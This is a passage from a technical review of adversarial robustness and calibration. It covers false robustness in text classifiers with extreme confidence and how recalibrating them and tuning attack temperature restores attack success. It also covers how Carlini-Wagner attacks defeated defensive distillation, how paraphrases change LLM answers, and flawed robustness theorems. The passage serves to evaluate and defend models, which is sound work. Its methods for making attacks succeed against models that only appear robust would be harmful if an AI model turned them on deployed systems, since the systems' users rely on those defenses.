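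The underconfident copy needs a more careful correction because the usual way of fitting a temperature fails. Its scores are so close together that the right temperature is around one millionth. Raina and colleagues used gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and at most 5,000 steps, and the average confidence after fitting was still 50.00004%. When every confidence is about 0.5000007, the loss hardly depends on the temperature, so 5,000 plain gradient steps starting from a temperature of 1 would change the temperature by less than 0.0001. This flat loss may be enough to explain the failure, though Raina and colleagues attribute it to the narrow range in which the temperature must lie (between 0 and 1).

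Raina and colleagues' alternative is to run an attack at several temperatures and choose the one that gives the lowest accuracy. Accuracy under attack is high at both extremes of temperature and low in between, so a standard search for a minimum works well. This lowered the underconfident copy's accuracy to 17.82% under TextFooler and 21.98% under DeepWordBug, close to the original model's accuracy. The method is slow, and an outside attacker would have to send many similar queries, which an online service might notice. They therefore recommend ordinary temperature scaling as the minimum for any robustness test.

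### Training at a high temperature

Training with a high temperature can move a class boundary because it changes the weights, whereas temperature scaling after training cannot. Raina and colleagues divided the scores by 200 during training but not afterwards. The table compares this with ordinary training, using gradient normalization in both cases.

| Attack | Ordinary, recalibrated | High temperature, not recalibrated | High temperature, recalibrated |
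|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 32.40 | 38.87 | 35.83 |
| TextFooler | 18.79 | 56.62 | 26.83 |
| PWWS | 21.36 | 61.01 | 31.49 |
| DeepWordBug | 21.11 | 67.20 | 35.18 |

After recalibration, a gain of 3 to 14 points remains, in exchange for one point of accuracy on unaltered reviews. But most of the apparent improvement is false. Under TextFooler, only 8 of the 38 points remain. The remaining gains are also uncertain, with standard deviations of 3 to 5 points over three training runs for every attack except BAE.

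A high training temperature also made models from four kinds of adversarial training more robust to attacks they had not been trained on. For three of the four, however, the comparison figures are identical to those the paper gives for versions without gradient normalization, so those comparisons may reflect both the change in temperature and the addition of gradient normalization.

Results on other datasets were less consistent. On sentence pairs that may be paraphrases, recalibrated accuracy under TextFooler rose from 38.83% to 43.92% at a training temperature of 10 but fell to 31.88% at 50. On news articles, it fell from 29.46% to 23.50% at a temperature of 20, although it rose when the network was trained on only a tenth of the data.

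Raina and colleagues suggest that the network compensates for the division by pushing its scores further apart, so an attack has to change them more. This cannot be the whole explanation, because multiplying every score by 200 would leave the decision boundary where it was. The network becomes more robust only if the top score's lead over the others grows proportionally more than the scores' sensitivity to edits, which they did not measure.

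Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, included high-temperature training in a larger comparison of text defences and found much bigger gains. On the same film reviews, a training temperature of 10 raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 9.94% to 47.84%, while the better of two forms of label smoothing reached only 17.92%. But in describing their evaluation, they do not mention recalibrating before the attacks. When Raina and colleagues recalibrated, the same temperature raised accuracy only from 18.79% to 23.23%. Much of the gain Wang and Lin report is therefore probably false robustness.

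### False correlations between robustness and calibration

If a robustness measurement depends on confidence, it can correlate with calibration even when true robustness does not. Whether this false correlation is positive or negative depends on the comparison.

Extreme confidence makes a network look harder to attack than other models. Someone who compared only the original film-review classifier and its overconfident copy would conclude that the worse calibrated model was three times as robust. An effect like this could hide a real link between robustness and good calibration, or make it appear reversed.

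Within one model, the inputs with confidence closest to 1 would seem hardest to attack. The model is usually right about these inputs, so their ECE is low. Easily attacked inputs would then appear worse calibrated even if every input had the same true adversarial distance. Qin and colleagues found that easily attacked images were worse calibrated, so it matters whether the Carlini-Wagner attack they used has the same weakness.

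Carlini and Wagner designed that attack partly to overcome a similar problem in image classifiers. Defensive distillation trained a network at a high temperature on the probabilities of another network, then set the temperature back to 1. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) shrank the scores before the softmax, made two other small changes, and got one of the failed attacks to succeed on 96.4% of images.

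The attack that Qin and colleagues used comes from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). They found that distillation at a temperature of 100 made a network's raw scores about 83 times as large, so the probabilities of the other classes, and often the gradients too, rounded to zero. Their attack uses the gap between two raw scores, which still has a usable gradient when the softmax does not. It succeeded on every image they tried, with or without distillation.

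Using raw scores is not enough by itself. An older attack that also used them failed on distilled networks because it gave equal weight to changes in every score, including those of classes the network had no chance of predicting. *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (2017) similarly argues that an attack that tracks only the difference between two scores can reduce that difference to zero, however large it is.

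The size of the scores can still affect the Carlini-Wagner attack through c, the weight it gives to the score gap. Multiplying all scores by 100 has the same effect as multiplying c by 100. For one network, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1, and always worked with c above 1 but was less effective. If that network's scores were 100 times larger, the best range for c would fall from between 0.1 and 1 to between 0.001 and 0.01. A thorough search over c adjusts for this, but a short search that starts from the same c for every network could overestimate the distances for networks with large scores.

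Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of search to compare versions of their attack, while Qin and colleagues used three. Using so few rounds could bias a comparison between networks. But Qin and colleagues ranked images within one network, where the overall scale of the scores is the same for every image, so false robustness of the kind found in text classifiers is unlikely to explain their result.

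Miscalibration could more easily distort the comparison between architectures by Tao and colleagues, because it uses PGD, which follows the gradient of the loss. Their most accurate CIFAR-10 networks probably had an average confidence of about 98%, close to that of the original film-review classifier, so the effect may be small there too. Recalibrating some of these networks before attacking them would test this.

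### Tests on newer models

Neither Raina and colleagues nor Wang and Lin included generative language models, partly because smaller networks trained for the task often classified text as well or better. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the recalibration test on a current large language model.

*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports that training image classifiers at high temperatures gives them "enormous robustness" against gradient-based attacks. These attacks can fail when the softmax saturates, so the result would be more convincing if it also held after recalibration or under an attack on the raw scores.

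*JevAdvBench* (2026) tests Jev, a model trained to make calibrated decisions, and reports that the classic text edits barely affect it. A well-calibrated model is less likely to have its confidence stuck near 100%, unless it is almost always right, but an attack can still miss edits that would change the model's decision.

Another approach is to apply edits chosen in advance and count how many answers change. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) does this with paraphrases for guard models, which screen text for unsafe content. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), heavy typing errors changed 17% of a small decision model's answers on one dataset, compared with 5% to 8.3% for larger models. The small model's ECE rose by 0.03, but the confidence interval included zero. Because the edits are fixed in advance and not found by a search, the model's confidence cannot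 distort the results, but the test may miss the most damaging edits.

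## Whether language models' confidence reflects sensitivity to wording

A language model may answer a question correctly but get it wrong when it is rephrased. If the model were less confident about such questions, users could tell which answers depend on the wording. Testing this requires different measures from those used for images, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixel values can, and a written answer has no single obvious probability.

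### Rewordings instead of distances

Researchers usually measure sensitivity to wording by starting from a set of rewordings that keep the meaning and looking at how the output varies over the set. They do this because the simplest distance between two texts, edit distance, is a poor guide to meaning. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Adding two letters turns "safe in pregnancy" into "unsafe in pregnancy" and reverses the right answer, while a paraphrase may replace nearly every word without changing the right answer.

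An ordinary paraphrase test measures how often a typical rewording changes the answer. A worst-case test asks whether any permitted rewording does. The two can differ enormously. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, the chance that at least one of k rewordings changes it would be

1 − 0.95ᵏ

which is 40% for ten rewordings and over 99% for a hundred. Real rewordings resemble each other, so the true figure rises more slowly, but it still depends on how many a researcher tries. A search that finds no harmful rewording doesn't prove that none exists either, as the text classifiers with extreme confidence showed.

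### Three sources of confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer in that exact wording. If the model assigns 0.7 to "Paris" and 0.2 to "It is Paris", the probability it assigns to their shared meaning is at least 0.9.

Confidence can also be a percentage that the model writes when asked for one. A third measure is agreement, for which the researcher collects several answers to the same question and calculates the share that match the most common one.

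Agreement among repeated samples for one fixed wording shows how concentrated the output distribution is for that wording. It is not tied to perturbation stability, because a model could give "1912" ten times out of ten for one phrasing and "1913" ten times out of ten for another. Agreement across rewordings is tied to stability by definition. If seven of ten rewordings produce "1912", confidence measured this way is 0.7 and the share of rewordings with a different answer is 0.3. The two numbers always add up to one, so they would be perfectly correlated for any model.

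Confidence measured by agreement across wordings may still be poorly calibrated. A model may give the same wrong answer to every wording and get a confidence of 1, or, when agreement is 0.7, its majority answer may be right far more than 70% of the time.

### Answers that change with the wording

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured how often ordinary paraphrases change the answers of 13 models. They used two sets of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). GPT-4.1-mini wrote and checked the paraphrases, and a second model had to confirm that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. Human annotators judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed with these checks in 92% to 98% of cases, so faulty paraphrases may explain a few of the changes in answers. Random sampling can't explain any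 of them, because the models always wrote the most probable next token.

The table gives selected results in percent. A set is one question in all its wordings, and its labels conflict if the model's answers don't all receive the same grade.

| Model and questions | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority answer | Original differs from majority | Sets with conflicting labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
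| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 38.4 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0 | 93.6 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B, GSM8K | 90.8 | 90.7 | 5.7 | 23.1 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7 | 60.3 | 17.7 | 47.6 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9 | 16.9 | 23.1 | 39.2 |

Accuracy hardly changes because losses and gains nearly cancel. For Qwen 3 4B on GSM8K, it fell by 0.1 points. If the only labels there are "right" and "wrong", 2.9% of all problems went from right with the original wording to wrong with the majority answer, and 2.8% went from wrong to right.

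The factual questions have a third label, "not attempted", for when the model declines to answer. Qwen 3 0.6B answered practically no SimpleQA question correctly under any wording, yet its labels conflicted in 8% of the sets, so it must have been switching between wrong answers and declining. For Qwen 3 1.7B, the labels conflicted in 47% of the sets, although only 0.9% of its answers were right. Declining is a crude expression of low confidence, and the wording seems to determine whether the smaller models decline questions they cannot answer or answer them wrongly.

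In another experiment with a similar result, Faghih and colleagues had models write paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it, and report that six of seven models then answered more questions correctly. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 9.2% correct to 12.3%, but it also attempted 81% of the questions instead of 49%, and its accuracy on those it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on attempted questions fell from about 17% to 5%. GPT-4o was the only model that gave fewer correct answers (18.4% against 20.9%), but it also attempted fewer questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 45% to 49%. Writing paraphrases first made some models attempt more questions without making their answers more reliable.

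Faghih and colleagues did not measure numerical confidence, so their results cannot show whether unstable answers are badly calibrated. They do matter for calibration indirectly, because unstable answers cannot all be right. Suppose a question has one right answer and a model gives "1912" to seven of ten wordings and "1913" to the other three. At most seven of its ten answers are right. If it is 95% confident in each of them, its average confidence is too high by at least 0.25, and we know this without looking up the date. Over all wordings of all questions,

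ECE ≥ mean confidence − mean share of the most common answer

This follows because accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common answer, and ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Stable answers do not guarantee a low ECE, since a stable answer can still be wrong. The inequality also applies only if the test set includes the rewordings, so a calibration test on the original wordings alone can miss the problem entirely.

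Among six Qwen 3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, larger models changed their answers less often. Letting a model reason at length before answering also went with fewer changes. None of the 13 models dates from 2026, and newer models may well be more stable.

### Confidence that holds steady

A confidence estimate can itself depend on the wording, even when the answer stays the same. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 language models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o. The questions came from four factual collections, with 1,000 test questions from each. For each question they used ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and computed

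robustness = 1 − average over questions of the standard deviation of confidence

They also sampled ten answers per question using one instruction and had GPT-4o group them by meaning. Their sensitivity score measures how much more the model's confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

The table shows some of their results, averaged over the models, for PopQA, a collection of questions about people and works that are often obscure. "Separation" is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

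| Source of confidence | ECE | Separation | Robustness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Token probabilities, rescaled | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Model's judgement that its answer is true | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Stated percentage | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Probe that reads the question only | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Probe that reads the question and answer | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

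(A probe is a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal activity.)

Steady confidence does not indicate good calibration. The models' stated percentages were about equally robust on PopQA (0.98) and SciQ, a set of school science questions (0.99), but their ECE was about four times as high on PopQA (0.61) as on SciQ (0.15).

The published averages for the ten methods allow a rough comparison. On SciQ, the steadier of two methods had the lower ECE in 16 pairs and the higher in 15, and the other pairs tied. On PopQA, the counts were 24 and 14. Any link between steadiness and ECE across methods is therefore weak. In a larger comparison that pools models and methods, Xia and colleagues also found only mild correlations between their measures and the established ones. For example, the Kendall coefficient between sensitivity and separation was 0.26, compared with 0.64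 between ECE and the Brier score.

The robustness score depends partly on how spread out the confidence values are. Platt scaling (second row), which is similar to temperature scaling but also shifts the scores, preserves the ranking of answers by confidence, and separation stays at 0.84. But it moves the values closer together, which raises robustness from 0.95 to 0.99 and lowers sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.04. The same happened on SciQ, where ECE got slightly worse. Squeezing any set of confidences into a narrow range makes them look steadier and also reduces run-to-run variance.

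In the extreme case, confidence does not depend on the answer. Xia and colleagues simulated this by giving each question a difficulty between 0 and 1 and setting the confidence to one minus the difficulty. ECE was 0.01 and separation 0.83, but sensitivity was zero. The probe that reads only the question behaves similarly in practice. It is well calibrated and steady, but it assigns the same confidence to "1912" and "1913" as answers to one question.

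The main weakness that Xia and colleagues report is low sensitivity. However, a high score alone doesn't prove that a method responds to meaning, because the formula counts any difference in spread, including a random one. In the simulation, an estimator that tossed coins scored 0.18, more than most real methods did.

Two choices limit what the robustness score can show about sensitivity to wording. The rewordings change only the instruction, not the question, so they are milder than the paraphrases Faghih and colleagues used. The score also excludes every instruction under which the answer changed. If the answer changes under every instruction except the default, only one confidence value remains, its standard deviation is zero, and the question counts as perfectly robust. The questions most sensitive to wording can therefore raise the score. Excluding these instructions serves the measure's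 purpose of isolating changes in confidence from changes in the answer, but it means the score cannot show whether confidence is lower where the answer is unstable.

### Calibration and paraphrases on the same sentences

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) used one dataset to measure both calibration and the effect of paraphrasing. Seven models read sentences from medical abstracts and chose which of four relations each described: direct causation, conditional causation, correlation or none. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each sentence, for more than 18,000 sentences in all. The table shows five of the models.

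| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, paraphrases | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 7B | 0.249 | 0.252 | 0.131 |
| Dolly 7B | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.363 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.149 |
| Dolly 12B | 0.202 | 0.215 | 0.564 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.339 | 0.326 | 0.493 |

The Dolly models are Pythia models with further training to follow instructions, so the first four rows form two pairs. In the larger pair, this training nearly quadrupled ECE. For every model, accuracy on original and paraphrased sentences differed by at most 1.3 points. Calibration could therefore worsen sharply without paraphrasing having much more effect on average accuracy.

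That is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Faghih and colleagues found stable average accuracy even though many answers changed. The Pythia models' low ECE is also unimpressive, because their probabilities were almost equal across the four options. The 7B model's average entropy was 1.32, out of a maximum of 1.39. A model that gives four options probabilities of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 is well calibrated if it is right a quarter of the time, but a tiny change in those probabilities can change its answer. The Pythia models could therefore easily be both well calibrated and extremely sensitive to wording.

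Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues found that the entropy of the Pythia and Dolly models' probabilities differed significantly between originals and paraphrases, and that Pythia was less certain about paraphrases. With thousands of sentences, though, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

None of these comparisons repeats the design that Qin and colleagues used for images. Faghih and colleagues measured sensitivity question by question but not confidence. Xia and colleagues measured calibration and steadiness on the same questions, but related them only across methods and models. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues reported calibration and accuracy as averages for each model. The attacks mentioned earlier on GPT-4's stated confidence do not show which questions were badly calibrated beforehand.

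An example-level test would take fewer resources than the image experiment. A researcher could record a model's confidence for the original wording of each question, rank the questions by the share of paraphrases that change the answer, split them into ten groups, and compute ECE in each. Comparing questions with equal confidence would then show whether sensitivity to wording helps predict correctness beyond what confidence already predicts. The confidence score could not be based on agreement across the same paraphrases, because the ranking would then just sort the questions by confidence.

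### What a worst-case measure can guarantee

Two recent works try to connect sensitivity and risk by proof. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, keeps apart two properties that discussions of language models often run together:

- decision robustness, the share of inputs whose final answer no permitted change can alter
- distribution stability, which is one minus the largest change in the model's token probabilities under a permitted change, averaged over inputs

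The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the change in probabilities at each token of the model's original answer. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

The main theorem concerns decision robustness. Let V be the rate at which attacks produce an undesirable output. Then

V ≤ 1 − decision robustness

The theorem assumes that the model never produces an undesirable output for an unaltered input, and that every attack stays within the permitted changes. Its third assumption, that an undesirable output differs from the original one, follows from the first. The bound holds because a successful attack alters the output through a permitted change, so the input was not robust. If the model produces undesirable outputs for unaltered inputs at a rate β, the bound becomes β + 1 − decision robustness.

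The same argument works if "undesirable" means "wrong". Suppose a model is wrong on 12% of questions and some permitted rewording changes its answer on 30%. An attacker using those rewordings can make it wrong on at most 42%. This bound is sound, but it follows almost directly from the definition and doesn't involve confidence. It also doesn't cover attacks that go beyond small changes, such as prompt injection, which hides instructions in a text the model reads. For those, Maloyan fits a curve to data and presents it as an empirical pattern without a guarantee.

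Another of the thesis's theorems caps decision robustness at one minus the probability that two randomly drawn inputs lie within the permitted distance of each other and receive different answers. The same reasoning applies to paraphrase tests, since a worst-case rewording does at least as much damage as an ordinary one. GPT-4.1's labels conflicted in 29.7% of the SimpleQA sets, so its decision robustness there is at most 0.70 if those paraphrases count as permitted changes.

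No such theorem exists for distribution stability, and Maloyan calls the missing bound an open problem. Suppose a question has two possible answers. A rewording that moves their probabilities from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51 changes the answer, although the divergence is only 0.0003. If the probabilities instead move from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.60 and 0.40, the divergence is 0.21 but the answer stays the same. A stable distribution therefore cannot guarantee a stable answer unless we also know the margin, which the Lipschitz bounds for images require too.

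Maloyan compared distribution stability and decision robustness in one small experiment with GPT-4o mini, making five slight edits to each of 20 prompts, such as inserting a word or changing punctuation. Distribution stability was 0.115 and decision robustness was 0.05. Both are very low for harmless edits, but decision robustness counts an answer as preserved only if the entire text is identical, and many of the changed answers may have meant the same thing. The model also wrote a new answer after each edit instead of following the original one. Once two answers differed by a word, the comparison matched unrelated positions, which probably explains much of the low distribution stability.

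According to a lemma in the thesis, a fixed step that processes a model's output cannot lower decision robustness, because it can turn different outputs into the same result but cannot turn identical outputs into different results. Reducing a long text to "right" or "wrong" is such a step, so robustness figures for whole texts and for short answers are not comparable. The experiment did not test the probabilities against true labels.

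### Sensitivity minus entropy

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, make a claim much closer to the question of whether confidence reflects sensitivity. They argue that a model should be uncertain wherever rewording changes its output, and measure the mismatch with a score:

SUA = sensitivity − λ × entropy

Sensitivity is the average divergence between the model's output distribution for the original input and for its rewordings. The entropy is that of the original distribution, and λ is a weight, by default 1. A positive score means that the output changes more than the model's uncertainty would suggest. Their main theorem states that

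worst-case risk ≤ risk + L × SUA + κ

where L links changes in the distribution to changes in risk, and κ is zero when the model's probabilities are correct.

The theorem is false. One error is that the proof replaces the largest divergence over all rewordings with the average. The average cannot be larger than the maximum, so a valid upper bound may no longer hold after the replacement. Another error is a reversed sign. The theorem assumes that λ × entropy is at least as large as a certain quantity ψ, so subtracting λ × entropy instead of ψ can only lower the bound, and the proof needs to raise it.

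A single example refutes the result. Suppose a model assigns two possible answers their true probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, under every wording. Its risk of error is 0.3 for both the original and the worst rewording. Sensitivity is zero, entropy is 0.61 and κ is zero. With λ and L both equal to 1, the theorem's upper bound on the worst-case risk is 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, but risk cannot be negative.

Averaging sensitivity over rewordings can also hide a large change under one of them. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.99 under the original wording and 19 of 20 rewordings, but only 0.5 under the last. If sensitivity is measured as the change in that probability, it averages about 0.02, less than the entropy of 0.06. The score is therefore negative, which is supposed to indicate adequate caution, despite the large drop under one rewording.

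Hiremath and Hiremath compute risk from the model's own probabilities, so even a correct version of the bound would not apply to real mistakes. When risk means the chance of error, it is one minus the model's confidence, and the "worst-case risk" is one minus its lowest confidence under any rewording. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording with 99% confidence has a worst-case risk of 0.01. We can prove that confidence under a rewording falls by no more than the largest change in the distribution, but this result involves neither entropy nor correctness.

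Their second theorem states that a high score implies a high calibration error. The proof asserts the key inequality without deriving it, and there are again counterexamples. In one, a model is 99% confident on the original wordings and right 99% of the time, but switches to a different answer, with equal confidence, when someone rewords the question. Its sensitivity is 0.98 and its entropy 0.06, but its ECE on the original wordings is zero. (The theorem includes a slack term for bin width and sampling error, but neither is relevant here.) If the test set also contained one rewording of each question, at most half of the answers could be right, and the inequality for unstable answers would put ECE at 0.49 or more. The intuition behind the theorem is therefore partly right, but the valid result requires including the rewordings in the test set and replacing the score with the share of the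 most common answer.

Hiremath and Hiremath also present their score as a single account of both sensitivity to small changes and overconfidence about ambiguous questions. But their table of failure types lists low sensitivity and low entropy for such overconfidence, so the score would not detect it. For these cases, they suggest separately measuring the spread of answers over repeated samples or paraphrases.

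In the paper's tables, training on the score improves ECE, error detection and accuracy under rewording. These results should not count as evidence for now. The paper does not name the language model or the datasets, describing one dataset only as "a standard open-domain QA benchmark", and it links to no code for the experiments. One example gives an ECE for a single input, although ECE is defined over a set of predictions. Nothing in the text shows that anyone ran the experiments, so whether the score finds errors that entropy alone would miss remains untested.
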